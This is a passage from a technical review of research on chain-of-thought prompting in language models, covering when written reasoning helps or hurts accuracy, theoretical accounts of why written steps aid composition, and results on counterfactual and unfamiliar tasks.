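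Among the three reasoning models, the instruction raised average accuracy by 3.1 points for o4-mini and 2.9 points for o3-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20 to 80% longer. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash always got right fell by 13.1 points. These models reason under any of the prompts, so the figures measure only the effect of adding the instruction, not the effect of reasoning itself.

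Meincke and colleagues found that when nothing in the prompt discouraged reasoning, many recent models wrote some steps anyway, and the instruction to do so then had little effect. Much of the apparent benefit of "think step by step" may therefore arise because the prompt it is compared with, "answer directly", makes models perform worse.

The study covers only one benchmark, and its models are now old. Its most lasting contribution is the method of running each question more than once, because a single run would have shown only the gains, not the losses.

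### Tasks that step-by-step reasoning makes worse

Psychologists have found tasks at which people do worse when they think in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this research to predict where chain-of-thought would lower a model's accuracy. They chose six types of task and built large versions of each. On three of them, thinking in words seems to hurt people because some things are hard to describe or because people tend to look for general rules, and Liu and colleagues expected it to hurt models too. On the other three, it hurts people for reasons that may not apply to models, such as a small working memory or a lack of training in logic.

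The results for GPT-4o, the model with the most striking changes, were:

| Task | Direct answering | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string follows an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognise a face among five | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions (passes needed; fewer is better) | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spot a logical inconsistency (one of three question sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
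| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments (clearest differences) | 80% | 87% |

In the grammar task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must judge whether a new string follows them too. An invalid string differs from a valid one by a single letter, and guessing scores 50%. Most of the models tested did significantly worse with reasoning, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%. These are different models, so not all of the 36-point gap is due to reasoning.

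The task with exceptions gives the best evidence of why reasoning can hurt performance. The model repeatedly goes through a list of ten vehicles, assigns each to one of two groups, and learns after each guess whether it was right. One feature predicts the group for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate, so the model could look up the earlier answers, which are still in its prompt. GPT-4o did well by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With reasoning, it was still getting about eight out of ten after 15 passes, apparently because it kept applying the general rule. When Liu and colleagues firmly told it to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as it had when answering directly, so the harm came from the strategy the reasoning followed.

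The effects were mixed on the other three tasks. Reasoning helped GPT-4o greatly with logical inconsistencies but lowered the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the three question sets. It made no significant difference on the tilted-cup task. It mostly helped on the apartment task, except that Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

Liu and colleagues checked whether they had chosen their tasks by luck. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from the results of Sprague and colleagues, and none showed as large an average fall as their own 50 comparisons. Human psychology therefore seems a useful place to look for failures, though this approach misses tasks that are hard only for models.

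No one appears to have published a rerun of the six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result but applies the idea to tests of social bias. It is unclear whether current reasoning models still do badly on the original tasks. They might have learned to notice when a general rule has stopped working; failing to notice this was the main problem in the vehicle task.

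### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Estimates of how much reasoning helps depend on how researchers obtained the direct answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could still write out its reasoning.

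The researchers tested 29 open-weight models in three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step, and in the second, the prompt requested only the final answer. In the third, the researchers forced a direct answer by writing the start of it into the model's reply and allowing at most 16 more tokens. One question was what to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model still wrote 84 tokens of explanation and correctly gave 3/2. When forced to answer directly, it gave 10 × 3/2, which is the result of the division, not the multiplier.

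On average, 43% of the requested answers on both GSM8K and MATH-500 were longer than 16 tokens. About two-thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step, and most of the rest only added text such as a restatement of the question. The models wrote long answers more often on harder questions. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers on GSM8K were long.

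The difference can be large for strong models. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones. A user would gain 2.7 points by replacing a request for the bare answer with the instruction to reason, but the 16.0-point gain is closer to the value of written reasoning. However, starting a model's reply and cutting it short to force an answer can change how it answers, which may partly explain the slip in the division question.

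In about one in five pairs of models, which model gained more depended on whether the gain was measured against requested or forced answers. On MATH-500, the gain over requested answers hardly rose with a model's accuracy, while the gain over forced answers rose by about one point for every point of accuracy. This weakens the conclusion of Meincke and colleagues that the instruction is most useful for older or smaller models, at least as a claim about reasoning itself. Strong models may appear to gain little because they already reason in the requested-answer condition, which was meant to exclude reasoning.

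Five solved examples with bare answers cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with requested answers, because the examples discouraged reasoning that had been helping, but 2.9 points higher than with forced answers. Adding a few solved examples to clarify the format of a new task may therefore unintentionally stop the model from working through it.

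Models can still write out their reasoning when their built-in reasoning mode is turned off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found explicit reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions with the mode disabled. When they strictly instructed five models to write only the answer, the share of answers with no additional text rose from near zero to about 40%, and average accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 15 points. Accuracy changed much less on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to select an answer.

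### Reasoning switched on and off

Most recent comparisons test a single model with its reasoning mode on and off. They probably understate the value of written reasoning, since a model may still reason in its visible answer with the mode off. The benefits still differ greatly between tasks.

Some of the largest gains come from tasks that require following a process. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), Qwen models had to predict a program's output or find an input that would produce a given output. Reasoning raised their accuracy by an average of 34 points. When the models had to write programs, reasoning was not consistently better or worse. This resembles the 2024 division between execution and planning, but there is another possible cause. Long reasoning sometimes used up the output limit before the model answered, which would hide some of the benefit.

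Nested sentences, such as "the dog the cat chased ran away", also require the reader to keep track of who did what. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude on such sentences. At the sixth level of complexity, reasoning raised accuracy on easy questions by 13.7 points when the sentence described something plausible and by 48.9 points when it did not. A model can often guess who did what in a plausible sentence from general knowledge. Reasoning helped most when that guess would be misleading, as it can also be on tasks with changed rules. Accuracy on hard questions about complex sentences still reached only about 60%.

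Gains are no longer limited to mathematics and logic. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models sort astronomical observations into five classes, reasoning added 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) found that reasoning helped Qwen3.6-35B in 18 of 20 groups of questions. The two exceptions tested judgement about teaching rather than subject knowledge. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, reasoning improved the identification of detailed emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but it lowered scores on simpler classifications in 36% to 57% of comparisons.

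A small average change can hide large gains and losses on individual tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models that accept images. Reasoning raised their average accuracy by just 0.9 points, but the change on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 13.9 points to a loss of 8.9. The main comparison allowed 1,024 tokens, which is few for reasoning models.

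Reasoning tends to lower accuracy when a model's immediate answer is already good. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests character-level operations, such as recognising palindromes. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, which was near the maximum on most of these tasks either way. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, reasoning helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some puzzles about everyday physics and the scope of words, where further deliberation sometimes replaced a correct first answer.

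Prompting may also produce useful reasoning less dependably than training does. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that Qwen3 gained about 5 points from its reasoning mode, while an instruction to reason lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 from 30.0% to 27.4%. On a second test set for the same task, however, reasoning raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%.

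Trained reasoning may help partly because it lets a model recover from mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with models trained to follow instructions. When a response to a MATH-500 problem contained at least one detected failure, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the others. Both groups were at least 96% accurate when no failure was detected. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the researchers describe as mostly pattern matching, the reasoning models scored lower overall (54.1% versus 58.4%). The models were trained separately, so differences in training may account for part of each gap.

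## Why written steps can carry over to new combinations

When a task combines familiar steps in a new way, a model that writes down each intermediate result can take the steps one at a time, and each step resembles something from its training. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a chain of thought to help with such tasks.

### Translating through a third language

In Liang and colleagues' translation example, a model has learned to translate English to French and French to German, but not English to German. Suppose it has to translate "The cat is sleeping" into German. Answering directly requires a link between English and German that no training example supplied. If the model first writes "Le chat dort", it can then translate that sentence from French to German, as it has learned to do, and get "Die Katze schläft".

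Written steps can carry over to a new combination only if each written result keeps everything the next step needs. Suppose a model translates "her book" into French and then translates the French into German. The French is "son livre", which can also mean "his book". The German is "ihr Buch" if the owner is a woman and "sein Buch" if the owner is a man, so a model working only from the French would have to guess. A written note that the owner is a woman would tell it which to use.

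Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the idea on real models with invented facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included questions that combine both facts, answered with and without written steps. The facts in the other 243 pairs appeared only separately.

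The test was to combine those separate facts, for example by naming the city where Russ's spouse was born. The models generally succeeded when they wrote the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they could recall each fact perfectly.

However, models can sometimes combine facts without writing anything. Balesni and colleagues' models did so when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one was a real fact from the model's original training. Newer models also do better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a January 2026 LessWrong post, includes questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions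 right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Strong models therefore depend less on written steps for short chains, but their accuracy still drops as the chain gets longer.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Documents tend to cover closely related things. A Wikipedia page about France names the capital, and a page about Paris describes the city's climate, but the France page typically does not describe the climate of Paris. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that this pattern in training data makes written steps useful. When a model is asked about the climate of France's capital, writing "the capital of France is Paris" connects two facts that it learned from different places.

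The argument has a simple form in terms of probabilities. Let A be something the model knows, C something it has to work out, and B the link between them. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model can learn both terms on the right from documents that mention A with B or B with C. It cannot learn the left side directly if A and C never appear together.

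For example, suppose A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 80% of the time. When A is 1, the chance that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model that has never seen A and C together has no better direct guess than 0.5. If its estimate for each link is a mixture of 90% truth and 10% coin toss, going through B gives about 0.69, which is much closer. Prystawski and colleagues proved that such an advantage exists between any two non-neighbouring variables in a chain, assuming that the training data show only neighbouring pairs and that an ideal learner mixes what it has seen with uniform guessing.

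They then tested the idea on more complicated networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1. They trained small transformers from scratch on samples that listed the values of some of the variables. In each network, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample. The models had to estimate the probability of one member of a pair from the value of the other, either immediately or after generating values for other variables. The samples came in three versions:

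- In the local version, each sample contained variables that were close together in the network.
- In the wrongly grouped version, the groups came from the structure of a different network, so variables that appeared together often had little influence on each other.
- In the full version, each sample contained nearly all the variables.

Intermediate steps clearly helped only in the local version, where the models did almost as well with intermediate variables they chose themselves as with the ideal ones supplied by the researchers. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. With wrong groups, the models had no accurate links to chain together and mostly relied on how common each value was overall. Steps were also unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in local training, because direct estimates were already almost perfect.

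Local training with steps also needed less data. It took about 200 million tokens to reach the accuracy that direct estimation from full samples reached after about 650 million, even when those samples included the tested pairs.

However, estimates from one or two chains of steps were worse than direct estimates. Each chain uses particular values for the intermediate variables, and those values may be unlikely. The estimates became better than direct ones only when the researchers averaged more than three chains.

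### A fixed amount of work per token

A second argument is that writing out steps lets a model carry out more operations in sequence. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once but needs the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another before the model produces a token. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it starts another pass through the layers and can use the earlier result.

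An easy way to track five cups in a row through a long list of rearrangements is to follow the instructions in order and write down the arrangement after each one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on an abstract version of this task. The models solved it with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions.

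Written steps also give a model more information during training, which could have explained the difference. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back as input. These models did much worse, especially when they had few layers. The same reasoning explains why, in an earlier test by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. The dots took up as much space as real working but contained no intermediate results for the model to use.

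Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer writing T steps can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per step. Suppose the first gate computes NOT x₁ and the second combines that result with x₂ using AND. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate, reads it back, and writes 1 for the second. Each step only requires looking up one or two earlier values and combining them, however many gates come before it. Without written steps, the same type of transformer cannot determine whether a sufficiently long string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s.

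How many steps a model needs is the subject of Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Their results depend on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | Rough number for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot follow every process that updates one of a fixed set of states, such as the cup arrangements |
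| Proportional to log n | 10 | Little more; still cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Can follow any such updating process |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | Can also decide whether a route exists |
| Any polynomial in n | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These theorems hold only under certain conditions. Li and colleagues assume a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, and allow a different network for each input length. They also require the size of each token's internal representation to grow slowly with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal let precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. For their positive results, they use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens) and slightly modify how the network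 normalises values. Several results about what transformers cannot do rely on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

The theorems are about what a transformer could compute with the right weights. They do not show that training will find those weights or that an instruction to reason step by step will produce the right steps. The argument also does not apply to long calculations that can be split into parts and done in parallel, such as a long sum.

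Limited depth does not fully explain why direct answers fail. To work out in a single pass where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B so that the first facts went into its lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. The model still could not combine them without writing out the steps.

Large models carry out far more steps when they write them down. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then had them add up the numbers for a list of words. They measured the longest list each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. When they answered directly, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 handled at most six words. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled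 2,176. Because a sum can be done in parallel, this result shows the practical value of written steps more than it tests the theory.

### A bound on the whole task

Liang and colleagues connect accuracy on an unseen task to accuracy on its steps. In a simplified notation, their first theorem is

R(F) ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The symbols have these meanings:

- F is the complete procedure, in which one model takes every step in turn and reads back what it has written.
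- R(F) is the average loss on the final answer to the unseen task. Loss is a penalty that is small when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability.
- T is the number of steps, including the one that produces the answer.
- R₁ to R_T are the average losses on the individual steps, measured when all the earlier steps are correct.
- k is the number of tokens the model writes in each step.
- B is the largest possible loss on a single token, which the researchers cap so that one very bad prediction cannot dominate.
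- log 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

The proof bounds the chance that the model makes its first mistake at each step. Before that mistake, everything the model has written is correct, so its state is of a kind that appeared in training. The model always picks the most likely token, so if it picks a wrong one, the correct token had a probability of at most one half. The correct token's loss is then at least log 2, and the average loss over the step's k tokens is at least log 2 / k. A model with a low average loss on a step therefore rarely makes a mistake there. The sum of these chances over all steps limits the loss on the whole task.

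The multiplier in front of the sum does not depend on T, so a longer task adds only the losses of its extra steps. But the bound can be loose. If each step has 10 tokens and the cap B is 4.6, the multiplier is about 66. Twenty steps with an average loss of 0.001 then give a bound of 1.3, which is much too large to guarantee near-perfect answers. The bound shows how errors on individual steps limit the overall error, but it is not a practical way to predict accuracy.

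Liang and colleagues also show that error sometimes has to grow with the number of steps. They construct a task in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so the loss on the whole task grows in proportion to the sum of the losses on each step. The error from limited training data grows more slowly, because one model learns from the examples of every step. With T steps and n examples per step, this error is roughly proportional to √(T/n), so nine times as many steps make it three times as large.

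### Testing the bound

To test these ideas, Liang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on Atom-Task, a set of operations on strings of Greek letters: reversing a string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. For example, doubling αβγ gives ααββγγ, reversing that gives γγββαα, and then swapping α with β and γ with δ gives δδααββ.

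The three training sets each contained about 5,000 individual steps, arranged in chains of different lengths. This table shows accuracy on new chains:

| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3-step chains, written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3- and 5-step chains, written out | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
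| 3-step chains, final answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Models that wrote out their steps handled much longer chains than they were trained on, while models that gave only final answers did not. The model trained on single steps learned the operations but did far worse on long chains than the one trained on three-step chains, even though both had practised about the same number of steps.

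In another test, the training chains left out one operation, which the model saw only by itself. When that operation was reversing, accuracy on nine-step tests was 87.1% with written steps and 5.5% without them. When it was doubling, accuracy was 66.7% with written steps and 3.4% without. These results suggest that written steps let a model use a separately learned operation in a new sequence, although Zhao and colleagues' experiments on letter strings seem to show the opposite.

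What the model writes at each step also matters. In the original format, each step records the current string and the operations still to do. Liang and colleagues removed this record and left the task otherwise the same. Average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step chains, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains. Without a list of the remaining operations, the model has to work out its place in the task from everything it has written so far. For an unfamiliar multi-step task, asking the model to restate the current result and what remains to be done could therefore be more useful than asking for longer reasoning.

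The researchers also trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K. Training with written solutions raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 2.5% to 39.1%, while training with answers alone raised it to only 8.2%. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 79.2% with written solutions but fell to 19.4% with answers alone, presumably because the training taught it to stop writing out steps. When the researchers chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, either model's accuracy changed by less than three points.

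That is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than the Atom-Task results. The training and test problems belonged to the same family, and Liang and colleagues describe the differences between them as shifts within that family. Both models had also already been trained on a lot of other text, so nobody can say which combinations of steps were new to them.

### How errors accumulate

Dividing a task into steps creates more chances for error. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. With a 1% error rate per step, a 20-step sequence is free of mistakes about 82% of the time, and a 100-step sequence about 37% of the time.

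By the same formula, small improvements in the reliability of each step can make much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues calculate the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s as ln(s) / ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, this is about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and about 693 when each is 99.9% reliable.

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. In the Atom-Task results, the error rate did not stay constant. The model trained on single steps completed 91.8% of three-step chains, which corresponds to about 97.2% accuracy per step. At that rate it would have completed 77% of nine-step chains, but it completed only 22.3%. Long chains probably made each step harder, because the model had never seen long lists of remaining operations in training.

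Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. In another version of the dictionary task, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and had them keep a running total. They filled the conversation with earlier answers, some wrong, and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the researchers judged whether each update was correct, whether or not the total it started from was right. Very large models without a reasoning mode were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but still got worse as errors increased.

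Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have learned through reinforcement learning to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possible reason is that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked on each turn more independently. The experiment placed errors in earlier turns, so it does not show that reasoning models ignore errors within a single chain of thought.

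Splitting a long task into separate pieces can limit the spread of errors, but if a piece has too little context, the model may be unable to notice a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) tries to balance containing errors with keeping enough context on long puzzles. It has the model look a few steps ahead to check its current step, and combines predictions from overlapping attempts.

### New steps and the choice of steps

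The bound is most useful when every step is familiar. If a step is new, writing it out does not teach the model how to do it. In base 9, for example, 7 + 5 is 13, and a model that writes 12 will get a long sum wrong even if it works column by column. Liang and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding a term for each step. The term measures how much a model's loss could differ between the training version of the step and the version in the new task, and the theorem guarantees little when that difference is large.

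The theory also explains little about how a model selects which steps to take. Atom-Task lists the operations in order, and Sinha and colleagues likewise specify which words to look up. In an ordinary unfamiliar problem, the model has to find the plan itself. It also has to select which earlier result to use next, which Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) call routing in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. For instance, a third operation might use only the first result, or the first two results joined together.

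To test what kind of training helps, Kong and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions that combined three string operations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, its accuracy on new combinations of four operations was 4.8%. Accuracy rose to 14.8% with reinforcement learning on single operations and to 42.6% with reinforcement learning on combinations of three. When the researchers left some operations out of the reinforcement learning, training on those operations in isolation did little for longer combinations, while training on them in combinations largely restored performance.

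A model still needs the individual skills first. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* found that reinforcement learning produced new ways of combining knowledge only when a model already had enough of the basic skills. Training directly on solutions to complex tasks tended to make models memorise particular paths instead.

Some evidence suggests that models can find useful steps without a plan. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, models with local training chose their own intermediate variables, and about 70% of the time these captured the whole connection between the two variables in the test. With wrongly grouped training data, the figure was 34%. A model could include many unnecessary variables in that experiment and still do well, but in ordinary arithmetic one unnecessary step can change the answer, as it did in the ferris wheel problem.

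## What tests on unfamiliar tasks show

In theory, writing out its reasoning should help a model combine familiar steps in a new way, but help much less when a step is itself new. Results from tests of this idea range from almost complete failure to nearly perfect scores. Much of the variation comes from how the model is supposed to learn the new rule. Some tests state the rule in the prompt, some leave the model to infer it from examples or by trial and error, and some never give it.

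### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave their 11 tasks with changed rules to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and early versions of Claude and PaLM-2. On ten of the tasks (all except writing programs), they compared prompts with and without "Let's think step by step". This table shows GPT-4's accuracy on seven of them, first without the instruction and then with it:

| Task and changed rule | Ordinary version | Changed version | Gap in points |
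|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 100.0% → 98.2% | 23.4% → 38.6% | 76.6 → 59.6 |
| Card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100% → 100% | 21% → 61% | 79 → 39 |
| Logic, with premises that defy common sense | 93.8% → 98.8% | 74.1% → 82.7% | 19.7 → 16.1 |
| Naming a note in a melody, in another key | 48.2% → 64.3% | 20.4% → 44.9% | 27.8 → 19.4 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 73.8% → 87.8% | 50.0% → 53.6% | 23.8 → 34.2 |
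| Predicting a program's output, counting positions from 1 | 58.4% → 73.5% | 18.6% → 24.8% | 39.8 → 48.7 |
| Locating objects, with rotated compass directions | 79% → 98% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 58.3 → 82.7 |

In SET, three cards normally form a valid set if each attribute, such as colour or number, is either the same on all three or different on all three. In the changed version, exactly two of the cards must have the same number. GPT-4 had to find the card that completed a set. The chain-of-thought instruction nearly tripled its accuracy under the new rule.

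The instruction narrowed the gap on six of the ten tasks and widened it on four, using the average for tasks with several changed versions. The fourth task where the gap widened was drawing objects upside down or on their side. On all four, the instruction helped the ordinary version more than the changed one or helped only the ordinary version.

The gap can narrow because the model gets worse at the normal version of a task. In one task, GPT-4 had to find the main subject and verb in English sentences with rearranged word order. The instruction reduced the gap from 22.4 to 7.4 points, but mostly because accuracy on normal sentences fell from 88% to 76%. For someone with a new task, accuracy on the changed version matters more than the gap. The instruction raised that accuracy on eight of the ten tasks, though sometimes by only a few points.

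GPT-4's failures usually did not come from ignoring the new rule. It answered every control question about the chess pieces' new starting positions correctly, but its judgements of the openings were barely better than guessing. In base 9, it got 90% of the control questions right but only 38.6% of the sums. The results for weaker models are harder to interpret. Claude got fewer than half of the base-9 control questions right, so it may not have understood base 9.

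The instruction to think step by step also lowered weaker models' accuracy on some sums. Claude's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 6.6% in base 16, and PaLM-2's fell from 98.7% to 82.2% in ordinary base 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that the instruction may make an easy task look harder than it is, or that the models had memorised answers to sums without learning a procedure they could write out.

Worked examples helped GPT-4 much more than the instruction alone. With 16 examples, its accuracy reached 88.4% in base 9, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Cheng and colleagues found that strong models gained little from examples in ordinary mathematics, so this result suggests that examples still matter when the rules are unusual. However, a single example cut accuracy from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11 and from 74.0% to 49.1% in base 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as extra digits.

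Part of the gap could be because the changed tasks are harder in themselves. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician might need an extra step to name a note in a new key, recalling it in the usual key and then converting it. But difficulty does not explain why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in base 9, which is closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are also more common in computing. Similarly, GPT-4 placed objects correctly 71% of the time when north and south were swapped, far more often than after a rotation. Some plotting software turns the vertical axis upside down, so the model may have seen that arrangement before.

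Wu and colleagues found that models that did well on the ordinary version of a task also tended to do well on the changed version. This suggests that some of the skill carries over, and they do not conclude that models only recite. Longer sums show signs of both recitation and carried-over skill. When the numbers had four digits instead of two, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9.

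### Counting letters in a shuffled alphabet

A model can also fail a changed task because it lacks a separate skill that the change happens to require. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued this in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a reply to two critiques of their earlier work. They had reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could solve many kinds of analogy problem without examples, and the critics found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet.

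The shuffled alphabet in the reply begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j, r. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then changing "f z t n" in the same way gives "f z t j", because the last letter moves one place along. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet instead would write "f z t o". Harder problems use steps of two places, so "x y l k" becomes "x y l b".

Webb and colleagues argued that the main obstacle was finding each letter's position in the list, which requires counting, a known weakness of language models at the time. They compared about 200 people with GPT-4 and with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. People did better than plain GPT-4 and about as well as the version with code, which used the code mainly to look up positions. Of that version's mistakes, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in one of the critics' experiments.

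The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning. They also ran plain GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 and the version with code at 1, and when the version with code refused to answer, they reran it until it did. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have shown how much each contributed. Still, the result shows that GPT-4 with code could apply the altered order once it had the letters' positions, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised analogies in the normal alphabet.

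The two sides also disagree about what the task should measure. People count the letters without running code, so a critic can reasonably treat counting as part of the problem. Webb and colleagues treat it as a separate skill, and think poor counting can hide an ability to reason by analogy. Finding out which step fails can help a user with an unfamiliar task, because a simple tool may be enough to fix that step.

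### Likely answers, familiar ciphers and taller stacks

Familiarity can affect the result even when a model applies the right procedure. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* using shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode the text, the model counts back the same number of places.

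Prabhakar and colleagues identified three influences on accuracy. The first is the probability of the answer, or how likely the decoded text is as ordinary writing. Varying this probability changed GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%, although the decoding procedure stayed the same. The second is memorisation. Models did unusually well with a shift of 13 letters, which people have long used online to hide spoilers and the answers to jokes. The third is noise, since a procedure with more operations gives a model more chances to make a mistake. They concluded that the models combine memorisation with genuine but error-prone reasoning.

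A new task can be harder for a model because its correct answers look strange. The base-9 sums also have this problem, since 7 + 5 = 13 is correct in base 9 but looks wrong to anyone used to base 10. Writing out the steps does not remove the model's bias towards the usual answer, because the model also chooses each step by probability.

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether worked examples teach a model a general procedure. They mainly used Blocksworld, a planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Worked examples clearly helped only when they were very specific to the type of problem. The benefit also faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although a person who understood the procedure could have continued it for a taller stack.

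These planning results mostly come from prompts with human-written examples, not from the zero-shot instruction alone, and the models tested were not trained to reason. Sinha and colleagues showed that newer models can carry out much longer procedures when told which steps to take, but a planning problem requires the model to choose the steps itself.

### Models trained from scratch on letter strings

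Zhao and colleagues gave their specially trained models problems made up of a string and the labels of two operations. Each operation was either "replace", which shifts every letter by 13 places, or "move", which puts the first letter last. Given the string APPL with "replace" and then "move", a model wrote NCCY as its reasoning and CCYN as its answer.

| What the test required | Whole response correct |
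|---|---|
| Pairs of operations from training | 100% |
| A new pair, with both operations familiar from other pairs | 0.01% |
| A pair with one operation absent from training | 0% |
| A pair with an operation absent from training, used twice | 0% |

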